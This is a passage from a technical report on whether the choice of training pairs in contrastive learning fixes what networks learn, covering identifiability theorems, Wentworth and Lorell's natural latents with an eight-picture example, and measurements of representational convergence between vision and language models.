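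One possible explanation is that crops disturb these latents only partly, so the positions of the object and the lamp are still roughly the same in both views. Another is that the code had more numbers than it needed for the content. In the simulations, codes with fewer numbers than there were content latents kept a mixture of the content, while larger codes used the extra numbers for style. The theorem requires exactly as many numbers as there are content latents, and nobody knows how many that is for ordinary photographs. According to *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026), Shrestha and Fu removed the need to know this by requiring sparse codes. However, their result is for collections of data that share content without being matched in pairs.

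### The same pairs with different networks

Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, found cases where different architectures trained on the same pairs learn different things, so the pairs alone don't decide what a network learns. An inductive bias is anything in an architecture or training procedure that favours some solutions over others that fit equally well.

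Their simplest example uses lists of numbers, each either 1 or −1, with a label that depends only on the first few. The augmentation leaves those few alone and multiplies the rest by a random factor between 0 and 1. Shrinking a number doesn't change its sign, so anyone can still recover the whole original list from any view. Strictly speaking, only the shrinking factor is style. The designer's choice of augmentation still determines the partition, but the designer might have expected the rest of the list to be style.

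Two different representations reach the lowest possible loss on this problem, 4.939. A linear classifier can read the label perfectly from one of them and does no better than a coin toss on the other. In practice the outcome depended on the network:

| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Accuracy on the label |
|---|---|---|
| Multilayer network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Multilayer network with a penalty on large weights | 5.040 | 89.5% |
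| Linear encoder | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The encoder with the worst loss gave the best classifier, because it was too simple to find the unhelpful solutions.

The researchers then added a few pseudorandom pixels to each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, so that a network could match views by those pixels alone. A vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer reached a much lower loss than a ResNet, but their codes were almost useless for recognising objects. The ResNet did not use the added pixels and still recognised objects well. In this case the designers had put an invented feature into the pairs, and whether it displaced the useful ones depended on the architecture.

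This test was deliberately harsh. With SimCLR's full set of augmentations and no added pixels, the three architectures behaved much alike, and the differences tended to grow when the researchers removed cropping or flipping. But even with ordinary augmentations, two views of an image share more information than one might expect. Saunshi and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of 5,000 pictures of the same kind of object an augmented view came from, and it was right more than 99.5% of the time. If two views share enough information to identify the photograph, something other than the choice of views must explain why networks learn to group dogs with dogs. *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning* (HaoChen and Ma, 2022) offers an explanation by showing that a network of limited capacity recovers the groupings that suit its architecture and ignores many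 others in the data.

*The Loss Is Not Enough* (Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues, 2026) is more recent and supports the same conclusion. Its experiments used data generated from points on a sphere, each with three coordinates. When all three coordinates could vary between views, a general-purpose network recovered them with an $R^2$ of at least 0.99 for all five ways of generating data. When both views always shared the first coordinate, $R^2$ fell to between 0.05 and 0.13 for three of the five.

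The content and style theorem predicts some of that drop, since two coordinates had become style. But a code that kept the shared coordinate in a simple form would have scored about 0.33, so a linear predictor couldn't accurately recover even the content. The theorem allows this because $h$ can be any invertible function, however complicated. With the same pairs, encoders built to reverse the generating process scored 0.88 or more. They recovered all three coordinates, including the two that training on those pairs should have made them drop.

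### What newer theorems add

Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, assess how well this kind of theory explains practice. They agree that changing an augmentation can make some latents harder or impossible to learn. But they find existing models of augmentation too simple to capture heavy crops, and most of the theorems assume unlimited data and perfect convergence. The theory barely covers architecture and doesn't cover initialisation. They also ask why networks sometimes learn latents that no theorem guarantees, such as position and rotation in Causal3DIdent.

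Von Kügelgen and colleagues' theorem also assumes that there are latent coordinates, some of which the augmentation changes and some of which it doesn't. Suppose an augmentation compresses a gas at constant temperature. If we describe the gas by temperature and volume, only the volume changes. If we describe it by pressure and volume, both change, although their product, which is proportional to temperature, doesn't. The assumption isn't circular, because the theorem requires only that some suitable description exists, and every suitable description leads to the same content. But it is false if no suitable description exists.

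Crops of photographs are a likely case, since one crop of the dog picture may show only the head and another only the lawn. If content has to be the same in every possible pair of crops, hardly anything in the photograph counts as content, and even the dog doesn't. Yet most pairs have a lot in common, as the test with 5,000 pictures showed. Two views of a photograph can share more or less, and a strict division into content and style can't represent these differences in degree.

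Mikulasch and Zenke (2026), in *Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals under Nuisance*, drop the requirement that content be copied exactly. In their model the two views share a signal that may change at random but remains partly predictable, like a dog's position from one video frame to the next. Nuisance is variation that, given the signal, has no connection with the other view. Under Gaussian assumptions and ideal training, the signal $s$ is a linear function of the learned code $z$ plus a constant:

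$$s = Az + b.$$

Here the training signal is whatever one view helps to predict about the other. Mikulasch and Zenke tested this on Causal3DIdent by pairing existing pictures. In one version, the object's position, rotation and hue were correlated across each pair. In the other, the spotlight and the background hue were correlated. They report that the networks recovered the correlated factors. Choosing which pictures to pair was enough to change the signal, without editing any of them.

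Their simulations also show how much the details of training matter. With 20 signal latents and pairs generated in the same way, $R^2$ was 0.99 with one method of estimating entropy and 0.44 with another, which they associate with SimCLR.

Reizinger and colleagues noted that proofs were mostly missing for methods without negatives, and several have since appeared. *Provable Affine Identifiability of Nonlinear CCA under Latent Distributional Priors* (2025) gives one for the kind of regularisation used in Barlow Twins, when the latents are nearly Gaussian. *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (2026) extends the guarantees to a broad family of losses. In the experiments of *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026), two methods without negatives recovered Gaussian latents with an $R^2$ above 0.999, while InfoNCE did worse in the larger tests. These results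 support the argument because they suggest that engineers can change the type of loss and still get the same latents in the ideal case. But they depend on assumptions about how the latents are distributed and related across views, and when nobody constructs the pairs, whether those assumptions hold is a fact about the world.

### Is "fixes" the right word?

For an ideal learner with a code of the right size, the pairs determine which information the code contains, but not generally how that information divides into separate concepts. For real networks, the pairs can rule features out, but they don't determine which of the permitted features a network learns. Even the ruling out works mainly for features that the augmentations scramble thoroughly. In the table, background hue scored 0.02 or less whenever the augmentations included colour distortion, while the features that the pairs permitted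 scored anywhere from near zero to 1.00.

Removing a feature from the final code doesn't always remove it from earlier layers. After training with small crops and colour distortion, background hue scored 0.02 in the final code but 0.58 in the layer before it. Engineers usually keep an earlier layer, as with SimCLR, so the representation they use can contain features that the training pairs were supposed to eliminate.

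Step 1 is therefore too strong as a description of actual training. Step 2 is more defensible, provided that "decides" doesn't imply "intends". Because step 1 is too strong, a shared view design can't by itself explain all agreement between networks. This doesn't necessarily support the natural abstractions hypothesis, since engineers also choose the architecture, the code size and the loss. Zaliaduonis and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks do well with limited augmentations because they favour local patterns that can appear anywhere in an image, which is how natural images are structured. If so, a bias that engineers built in because it suits the visible world determines part of what the pairs leave open.

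## Are natural latents also relative to a choice of views?

The main theorem about natural latents covers any two agents that make the same predictions, but it applies only once someone has divided the agents' observations into parts. The two views of a positive pair are one such division. If different divisions give different natural latents, then the theory has a version of the view design problem, even though it involves no augmentations or engineers.

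### Mediation and redundancy

Call the two parts $X_1$ and $X_2$. Wentworth and Lorell place two conditions on a latent $\Lambda$. The first, mediation, is that the parts are independent once we know $\Lambda$:

$$\Pr(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = \Pr(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,\Pr(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

The second, redundancy, is that either part is enough to work out $\Lambda$, so that there are functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ with

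$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. Mediation ensures that $\Lambda$ accounts for everything the parts have in common, and redundancy excludes anything that can be learned from only one part. Each condition is easy to satisfy alone. $X_1$ is always a mediator, because $X_2$ adds no information about $X_1$ once we know $X_1$. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of it, but it may not be a mediator, because the patches may have more in common than colour.

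Real systems rarely meet the conditions exactly, so the theory measures the deviation in bits. The mediation error is the information that $X_1$ and $X_2$ still carry about each other once we know $\Lambda$. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about $\Lambda$ that remains after we observe only one part.

### What the theorem guarantees

The central result is that a mediator determines every redundant latent. Suppose $\Lambda$ mediates between the parts and some other latent $\Lambda'$ is redundant across them. Then we can compute $\Lambda'$ from either $X_1$ or $X_2$ alone. Given $\Lambda$, the two parts are independent, so the two copies of $\Lambda'$ computed from them are independent as well. But the copies are always equal, and a variable can be independent of itself only if it is constant. So once we know $\Lambda$, $\Lambda'$ can have only one value. In an earlier post, Wentworth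 and Lorell picture $\Lambda$ as a pipe between the parts, where anything that shows up at both ends must have gone through the pipe.

The result still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority side is nearly redundant, with a redundancy error of 0.058 bits, because it differs between the batches only if the coin is close to fair. Given the bias, the uncertainty about the majority side is then at most twice that error, or about 0.12 bits.

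Suppose Alice and Bob make identical predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$ but may use different latents to explain them. Alice wants a guarantee that she can compute her latent from any mediating latent Bob might use. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's own latent mediates, she has this guarantee if and only if her latent is natural. The "if" is the result about mediators. For the "only if", Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent, so Alice's must be a function of each, which is the redundancy condition. If both agents use natural latents, each can compute the other's, so they have the same concept up to relabelling.

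This is a strong result, because it places no restriction on what the agents are made of or how they learned. But it assumes that Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of $X_1$ and $X_2$, and that they agree on "*some* way to break up X" into $X_1$ and $X_2$. Treating the whole observation as a single part doesn't remove the need for the second assumption, because, as the discussion under Wentworth and Lorell's paper explains, the proof needs redundancy over two distinct observables. Nothing about an undivided photograph makes one latent more natural than another, much as Locatello and colleagues' learners couldn't find the true latents from unpaired photographs.

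In contrastive training, the two views of a positive pair can serve as $X_1$ and $X_2$. Content always stays the same across the pair, so it is redundant, but redundant information isn't always content. If an augmentation always inverted an object's hue, hue would be style because it would differ in every pair, yet it would also be redundant because the hue of one view could be worked out from the other. Apart from odd cases like this, content is whatever is redundant across the views, and it is a natural latent if everything else about them varies independently.

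### Eight pictures and many concepts

The following example is original to this report. Suppose a picture has three visible properties: its class $C$ (dog or cat), its hue $H$ (brown or grey) and its position $P$ (left or right). The properties are independent and each value is equally likely, so the eight possible pictures are equally common. Engineers make the second view by changing some of the properties of the first.

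| How the second view differs from the first | Natural latent |
|---|---|
| New random hue | $C$ and $P$ |
| New random hue and position | $C$ |
| New random class and position | $H$ |
| Class and hue both flip in half of the pairs | $P$ and $C$ XOR $H$ |

In the first design, both views show the same class and position, so the pair $(C, P)$ is redundant. The hues are independent of each other, so the views are independent given $(C, P)$, and both conditions hold exactly.

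In the second and third designs, the learners see the same eight pictures equally often, and the two collections differ only in which pictures belong together. Yet one learner's natural latent is class and the other's is hue. In these pictures, knowing that an animal is a dog doesn't help predict whether it is brown, so neither latent is a function of the other, and translation between them fails completely.

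This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its first premise, that the learners agree about pairs, is false here. The learners agree about pictures, but half of the pairs in the third design match a dog with a cat, which never happens in the second.

The last, stranger design preserves the XOR ("exclusive or") of class and hue. XOR separates the cases where two yes-or-no properties match from those where they differ. Here it puts brown dogs and grey cats in one group, and grey dogs and brown cats in the other. When class and hue flip together, a brown dog becomes a grey cat and stays in the same group. Either view is enough to determine the group. Given the group and the position, a brown dog in the first view is equally likely to be paired with a brown dog or a grey cat in the second. So this category, which is about as gerrymandered as "grue", is part of an exact natural latent.

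The same method works for any grouping. However the eight pictures are grouped, we can pick one at random as the first view and draw the second at random from the same group, allowing the same picture twice. The views are independent given the group, and either view alone determines the group, so the group is an exact natural latent. Eight things can be grouped in 4,140 ways, so the same eight pictures support 4,140 different natural latents, including the trivial one where every picture is in a single group.

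Even the coin-toss team's random piles of gas boxes qualify under Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, as long as the learner can tell the boxes apart. This theorem doesn't make the smoothness assumption that excluded the piles from the content and style theorem.

*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a review of Wentworth's research programme, separates two claims within the natural abstractions hypothesis that people often conflate. The first is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions, and the second is that redundant or conserved information is a good mathematical description of those abstractions. The eight pictures are a problem only for the second claim. If any grouping can be a natural latent over some set of pairs, then satisfying the two conditions can't be what makes a concept natural in the ordinary sense, unless something also restricts which pairs count.

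Like Harwood's grid game, the example would be an unfair test of the first claim, because its three properties are independent, whereas real dogs have many properties that occur together.

### Views that partly agree

The designs so far either copy a property or randomize it completely. Suppose instead that an engineer draws a new random hue in only half of the pairs, so the hue flips with probability 0.25. Content is still well defined as class and position, because hue sometimes changes.

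But $(C, P)$ is no longer an exact natural latent. The hues now match in three quarters of the pairs, so the hue of one view is evidence about the hue of the other. If $q$ is the probability of a flip, the mediation error is $1 - h(q)$ bits, where

$$h(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q).$$

For $q = 0.25$ this is about 0.19 bits. Adding the first view's hue to the latent removes the mediation error but creates a redundancy error of $h(q)$, about 0.81 bits, because the second view doesn't reliably reveal that hue.

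| Probability that hue flips | Error if the latent leaves hue out | Error if the latent includes hue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.005 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Other latents can balance the two errors, but none removes both. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) explains why, using two older definitions from information theory. Gács and Körner's common information is the most information that two observers can each extract from their own observation and be certain to agree on. Wyner's is the least information that fully explains the correlation between the observations. An exact natural latent exists only if the two quantities are equal. For hue with a flip probability of 0.25, Gács and Körner's is 0 and Wyner's is about 0.61 bits.

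Exact natural latents are therefore fragile. If a shared bit is replaced with a random one 1% of the time (the second row of the table), Gács and Körner's quantity drops from 1 bit to 0, although the observations still share about 0.95 bits statistically. Content is fragile too, because a single rare change is enough to turn hue into style. Approximate natural latents are less fragile. In the second row, including hue adds an error of only 0.05 bits, so anyone willing to tolerate a small error would still count it as shared. But how much error to tolerate is then another choice.

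A follow-up post, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026), calculates the price for a simple case. Alice and Bob watch a room through cameras in opposite corners, and each feed is a single Gaussian variable. If the correlation between the feeds is $\rho$ and a latent explains all of it, then at least one of them lacks at least

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+\rho)$$

bits of the latent, in the sense that the other person's feed would supply them. The shortfall grows towards half a bit as the feeds become more alike, and disappears only when they are identical.

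Something similar happens with a die of unknown bias. If Alice and Bob have each rolled it the same large number of times, adding Bob's rolls to Alice's doubles her sample. This halves the variance of her estimate, so she gains half a bit of information no matter how many rolls she started with. The post's conclusion that observers with different views "never hold exactly the same concept" is too strong as a general statement, because the eight pictures do have exact natural latents. And when two people share many bits, lacking half a bit hardly prevents them from understanding each other.

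According to the series' *Introduction*, which acknowledges that the real universe isn't even approximately Gaussian, when feeds have many features, the best shared latent keeps the features on which the views are strongly correlated and drops the weakly correlated ones entirely. An engineer who controls how strongly each feature carries over between views would therefore control which features enter the shared concept.

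### Agents who almost agree

Two real agents never assign exactly the same probabilities to everything, so it matters how far the first premise can be relaxed. Wentworth and Lorell found in 2024 that it can be relaxed much less than they had hoped. Their counterexample, in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, is a communication channel that carries a million bits, with input $X_1$ and output $X_2$.

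Suppose Alice is almost certain that the channel works perfectly, and Bob is almost certain that the output has nothing to do with the input. Each gives the other's theory a probability of $2^{-50}$, or about one in a quadrillion. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their distributions is only about 50 bits, so about 50 bits of evidence would move either of them to the other's position. But Alice's approximate natural latent is the entire million-bit message, and Bob's is empty. So no general bound can guarantee that distributions close in this sense have similar natural latents.

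One commenter doubted that this is a defect, because a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can rightly change the categories scientists use across a whole field. Another reply was that Alice and Bob live in very different worlds, and that the training sets of real systems probably don't differ in this way. I find the second reply persuasive, because someone who thinks a channel works and someone who thinks it is broken disagree substantially, even though fifty bits is small next to a million.

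Wentworth and Lorell also found a partial fix, which is to build the natural latent in a standard way, by resampling each part of the system given the rest. In the channel example, latents built this way still differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal, but Alice and Bob agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of the latent implies about the channel. A month later, they added a general bound for such latents. They call the bound mediocre because it gets worse as the number of variables grows. In the 2025 discussion of their paper, the problem was still open for the ordinary version of the theorem, although a version based on Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which favours short programs, avoids it.

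None of these repairs would help the learners with the eight pictures. One learner assigns zero probability to a dog paired with a cat and the other assigns it a probability of one half, so the divergence between their distributions is infinite. Different augmentations can easily produce such disagreements.

### Parts of the world

A defender of natural latents can object that the example misuses the theory, because an edited copy of a photograph isn't another part of the world. Wentworth and Lorell typically picture $X_1$ and $X_2$ as separated in time or space, although they add that "the math will not require that assumption". Wentworth would probably reject the whole comparison with contrastive training, since he commented under the paper that anyone who tries to apply the theory directly to large language models is "probably very deeply confused".

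The theory looks much better with that restriction. In a box of gas, temperature is the natural latent for any two chunks that are large enough and far enough apart, so it hardly matters who chooses them. When the choice does matter, the reasons are physical. If two containers of gas push against each other through a movable piston, they settle at the same pressure but can keep different temperatures, so pressure is the natural latent across the two. If a heat-conducting wall separates them instead, they share a temperature. The natural latent still depends on which parts we compare, but everyone who compares the same two containers will find the same latent.

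Critics have objected that the definitions depend on the choice of variables. Wentworth answers that locality justifies dividing the world by place and time. Physical influences pass from each place to its neighbours, which strongly favours this division. Someone could define variables that mix the states of five distant patches of space, but an evolving creature's senses wouldn't mix the patches that way. Wentworth adds that the remaining choice of how to describe each patch makes no difference. That is correct for natural latents, since both conditions depend only on what information each part contains.

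One critic replied that physicists often describe a set of particles by their centre of mass and each particle's displacement from it. This description is sensible, but it isn't local. In the ordinary description of a chair, you can tell roughly where the chair is from any leg or slat, so its position is redundant across its parts. In the physicists' description, only the centre of mass gives the position, because the displacements stay the same if someone slides the chair across the room. Both descriptions contain the same information, but the position is redundant only in the first. Requiring locality can exclude the second description, but then locality, not the two conditions, makes the chair's position a natural concept.

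Locality also doesn't settle how large the parts should be. Wentworth and Lorell point out that two single flips of a biased coin have no good natural latent, because one flip gives so little information about the bias, while two batches of 1,000 flips do have one. Similarly, one can't tell from a single atom that it belongs to a dog, and even a single dog might be atypical, such as one with three legs. Wentworth therefore takes the parts to be random sets of a thousand or more dogs, so that the general properties of dogs can be learned from each set. But one can't assemble such sets without already knowing, at least roughly, which things are dogs.

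### Which properties to compare

Wentworth responds to this circularity by comparing it to clustering, in which an algorithm groups similar data points. A standard algorithm starts with a guess about which points belong together, then repeatedly works out the typical properties of each group and reassigns the points accordingly. Each of these two steps depends on the result of the other, but the procedure usually settles on one of a few possible answers. Wentworth thinks "dog" is circular only in this harmless way.

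A commenter objected that this replaces the problem of choosing objects with the problem of choosing properties. A clustering algorithm needs axes to measure similarity along, and there are nearly infinitely many. The commenter argued that we think of genomes, fur and barking because we already know what dogs are like. Wentworth accepted that choosing axes is a separate problem, and proposed to solve it by looking for clusters that hardly depend on which axes we use. For example, you get a cluster of dogs whether you group animals by their genomes or by their faces, fur and sounds.

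This is a good answer to the XOR concept. Nobody can tell from an animal's species alone, or from its colour alone, whether it is in the group of brown dogs and grey cats, so the concept would disappear under most choices of axes. Real dogs can be recognised from many separate properties, and no engineer arranged that. But robustness over "most" axes presupposes a choice of which axes to count. If every possible predicate counts equally, Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem applies, and no cluster is favoured over any other. The defender must first restrict the predicates to something like physically measurable properties. That seems reasonable to me, but it is an additional assumption about which comparisons are legitimate, and the theorem doesn't supply it.

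Dividing the world by place also doesn't necessarily favour the concepts that people care about. Crops are the augmentation most like Wentworth and Lorell's separate patches of the world, and colour is their own example of something redundant across patches. But von Kügelgen and colleagues' network, when trained with crops alone, learned the background colour and largely missed the object's class.

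## What does the measured agreement between models show?

Von Kügelgen and colleagues could make a network learn or discard background colour by changing the augmentations. Step 3 of the argument is that models that agree learned from pairs made in similar ways, so it is false if models with really different designs agree. The best-known evidence of agreement comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, in which Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola (2024) conjectured that networks converge, as they scale, on a shared statistical model of reality, even across different objectives, data and modalities (kinds of input, such as images and text).

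### Counting shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues measured whether a vision model and a language model place the same things close together. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, repeated the test with 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The vision model gets the pictures and the language model gets the captions. For each item $i$, researchers list the $k$ items whose codes lie nearest to its own in each model, usually with $k = 10$. The mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is the average share of the two lists that matches:

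$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |A_i \cap B_i|,$$

where $n$ is the number of items, $A_i$ and $B_i$ are the two models' lists for item $i$, and $|A_i \cap B_i|$ is the number of items on both lists.

Here is an invented example with five items and $k = 2$. The vision model places items that look alike close together. The language model places the dog closer to household objects, because captions about dogs often mention homes.

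| Item | Nearest two in the vision model | Nearest two in the language model | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | wolf, hare | cup, hare | 1 |
| Wolf | dog, hare | hare, dog | 2 |
| Hare | wolf, dog | wolf, dog | 2 |
| Cup | teapot, hare | teapot, dog | 1 |
| Teapot | cup, hare | cup, dog | 1 |

Seven of the ten places match, so the score is 0.7. Random lists would score 0.5 on average, because each list contains two of the four other items. In the real test each list contains 10 of 1,023 items, so chance agreement is about 0.01.

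The score depends on which items are on each list, not on how far away they are. If the cup and teapot were a hundred times farther from the animals in the vision model, the lists and the score would stay the same.

On this measure, more capable language models share more neighbours with vision models. In Gröger and colleagues' replication, the correlation between overlap and capability was about 0.85. The language models were BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA, all from 2023 or earlier, so the test included no models close in capability to the strongest of 2026.

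### What the compared models have in common

The vision models in this test came from five families with quite different training. One family learned to predict human labels. MAE reconstructed hidden patches of images, DINOv2 matched augmented views of the same image, and CLIP matched pictures with their captions. The fifth family consisted of CLIP models with extra training on labels. The language models learned by predicting text, so their training included no cropping or colour distortion.

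Shared augmentations therefore can't explain why these language models agree with vision models. If "pairs made in similar ways" means similar augmentations, step 3 is false of the most prominent evidence for convergence.

A defender can read the phrase more broadly. A classifier has to treat two photographs labeled *dog* alike, so labels create something close to positive pairs. Captions do too, and in both cases people decided what counts as the same. Step 3 is true on this reading, but view design is only one of several things the models share. People also took the photographs and wrote the text, and every model in the test is a transformer.

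The test also has its own view design, because comparing a vision model with a language model requires first deciding that a picture and its caption show the same thing. Captions mention dogs far more often than the exact shade of a lawn. A network trained on crops alone, which sorts scenes by background colour, would probably share few neighbours with any language model, even though the colour of a lawn is as real as the dog. A high score therefore shows that a vision model groups pictures by the things people write about.

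### Agreement beyond chance

The other main measure in this debate is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which uses the similarities between all items, near and far. For each model, researchers fill a table with the similarity of every item to every other and centre it to get $\bar{K}$. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle \bar{K}_A, \bar{K}_B\rangle}{\lVert \bar{K}_A\rVert\,\lVert \bar{K}_B\rVert},$$

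which is 1 when the two tables are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. In a passage that Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, quote, Huh and colleagues reported only "a very weak trend of alignment" under CKA.

Gröger and colleagues found that raw CKA did rise with model size, but that greater width and depth both inflate it. Width matters because two unrelated codes with $d$ numbers each, compared on $n$ items, get a CKA that grows with $d/n$. Some of the codes in this test had eight times as many numbers as there were items. Depth matters because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. A 24-layer and a 32-layer model have 768 pairs of layers, any of which could score high by chance, and deeper models have more.

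To correct for this, they shuffle the captions so that each picture gets a random one, and repeat the whole procedure many times, including the search for the best layers. The threshold $c$ is the score that shuffled data exceed only 5% of the time. If the raw score $s$ is above $c$, the calibrated score is $(s-c)/(1-c)$; otherwise it is zero. Suppose a small model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.20, and a large one scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40. The raw score rises with size, but the calibrated score falls from 0.25 to about 0.17.

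After calibration, the correlation between CKA and language-model capability dropped from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues also found that models agree on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on local neighbourhoods but not necessarily on larger-scale structure.

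In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) point out that that contrast mixes two questions, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, they joined all the items in each model into a minimum spanning tree, the network of links with the smallest total length that connects everything, and counted the links that two models share. This score ignores distances but covers the whole collection, and after calibration it too rose with model size.

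They then gave less weight to a shared link or neighbour when the models disagreed about its length. At a medium level of strictness, where a 10% mismatch cuts the weight to 0.39, neighbour overlap kept 39% of its original value and tree overlap kept 35%. Some drop was inevitable, since any extra requirement lowers the score. The rise with model size also flattened at both scales, which is more informative than the drop.

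Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute parts of both studies. They prove that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the vision and language models they tested, these links made up about 88% of those shared by two trees, so tree overlap mostly reflects neighbour overlap. The remaining links matched more often than chance in nearly all model pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that these matches increase with model size.

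They also traced much of the lost CKA trend to the way Gröger and colleagues calibrated the best-matching layers. The chance threshold depends on the layer whose codes spread over the most dimensions, and in some model families it grows as fast as the score. Calibration changed the size trend from 0.68 to −0.85 for LLaMA, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 for Pythia, another model family. When they fixed the layer in advance, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence "remains open".

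Even the trend in neighbour overlap depends on such choices. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme values before comparing codes. When Shi and colleagues left out that step for a middle layer of the BLOOMZ models, the rank correlation between model size and neighbour overlap went from 0.84 to −0.92. All these trends are rank correlations over a handful of model sizes, so a few changes of order can change them a lot. It is well established that vision and language models share more neighbours than chance would produce, but their convergence as they grow is less certain than the original claim suggests.

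### How much do they agree?

Agreement above chance can still be slight. Koepke and colleagues reported in 2026 that neighbour overlap drops sharply on larger collections of images. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this drop to the change in scale. Among 256 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours of a picture of a dog may be assorted animals, but among 16,384 they may all be dogs of similar breeds, so models have to agree on finer distinctions to get the same score.

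In their own measurements, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 with 256 pictures to 0.0085 with 16,384. The overlap expected by chance fell faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006. Relative to chance, the overlap therefore rose from about 2 times to about 14 times, even though at least nine in ten pictures in the larger collection had no shared neighbour.

Shi and colleagues ran the same test on models with more in common. They measured the slope of the decline on logarithmic axes. The last column of the table below converts each median slope into the share of overlap that would remain after a 64-fold increase in the number of pictures.

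| Models compared | What differs | Slope | Overlap kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two runs of one language model | random seed | −0.01 | 96% |
| Two vision models | training recipe | −0.21 | 42% |
| A vision and a language model | recipe and modality | −0.57 | 9% |
| Chance | everything | −1.00 | 2% |

Models that have more in common keep more of their agreement at fine scales, as someone who accepts step 3 would expect. But the table covers only 29 pairs of models, and changing the modality changes the models' input as well as their design. A caption leaves out most of what a picture shows, so a language model that reads only the caption couldn't reproduce a vision model's fine distinctions, whatever its design.

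### The influence of the objective

The training objective is a plausible explanation for why models agree. Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, compared 64 vision models on 23 sets of images to test whether the relative similarities between models carry over from one set to another. For example, if model A is more similar to B than to C on photographs of pets, is that also true on satellite images?

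These relationships were most consistent among self-supervised models and less consistent among classifiers and models trained on images and text together. Architecture and size mattered little. The image-text models had the highest similarities, even though their relationships were less consistent. The finding doesn't isolate the effect of view design, because the self-supervised group includes both models that match views and models that reconstruct images. Ciernik and colleagues also used existing models, whose objectives tend to vary together with other attributes, such as the training data.

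Shi and colleagues could separate the objective from the pairs in an idealised model. An input $x$ gets a partner $x'$ with a probability proportional to how common $x'$ is, multiplied by $\exp(K_\star(x,x')/t)$, where $K_\star$ is a table of similarities and $t$ is a constant. This is a pairing rule, so in the report's terms $K_\star$ describes the view design. One learner minimises the InfoNCE loss and another minimises a different contrastive loss, called spectral. With enough data and under some further conditions, the InfoNCE learner recovers $K_\star$ itself. If $D$ is the squared distance between two inputs according to $K_\star$, the spectral learner represents it as

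$$2\left(1 - e^{-D/(2t)}\right).$$

With $t = 0.5$, squared distances of 1 and 2 become about 1.26 and 1.73. The order stays the same but the proportions change, so each point has the same neighbours in both learners' representations, but at different relative distances.

This is the pattern that Gröger and colleagues found in real models, and here the pairing rule alone determines which items are near each other. But two of Shi and colleagues' own experiments count against treating shared neighbours as a sign of shared pairs. They trained small image networks with the two losses on 500,000 images, and all 64 pairs of networks failed their test of agreement on neighbours. They also found that, after allowing for a change of scale and a shift, an increasing function like the one above explains almost none of the remaining difference between existing vision and language models.

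Agreement between models can also depend on minor details of training that have nothing to do with the choice of views. Shi and colleagues varied only the training procedure of a linear autoencoder, a very simple network. Without any constraint on the weights, none of the 48 pairs of runs agreed on neighbours or distances at any finite sample size. With weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights, the runs agreed reliably from 4,096 examples upwards.

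### Similar predictions with different codes

In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) show that good performance isn't enough to explain why models agree. They study models that give a label or next word $y$ a probability proportional to $\exp(f(x)\cdot g(y))$, where $f(x)$ is the code of the input and $g(y)$ is a vector for the label. Many classifiers and language models have this form. If two such models make exactly the same predictions, and their codes and label vectors vary in enough directions, one model's codes are an invertible linear function of the other's. But Nielsen and colleagues prove that nearly identical predictions don't guarantee this linear relationship.

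A small example based on their construction shows why. Suppose a model has four labels, with the vector for *dog* pointing north, *wolf* east, *teapot* south and *cup* west. A second model is the same except that *teapot* and *cup* are swapped. In both models, the code of each picture points towards its correct label. If the label vectors have length 10, both models give the correct label a probability above 0.9999, and their outputs differ only in how they divide the remaining probability among the wrong labels.

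The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions is about 0.0007 bits. If the label vectors have length 20, it falls below a ten-millionth of a bit, even though the codes stay the same. The codes for dogs and teapots are opposite in one model and close together in the other, and no linear function can turn one arrangement into the other.

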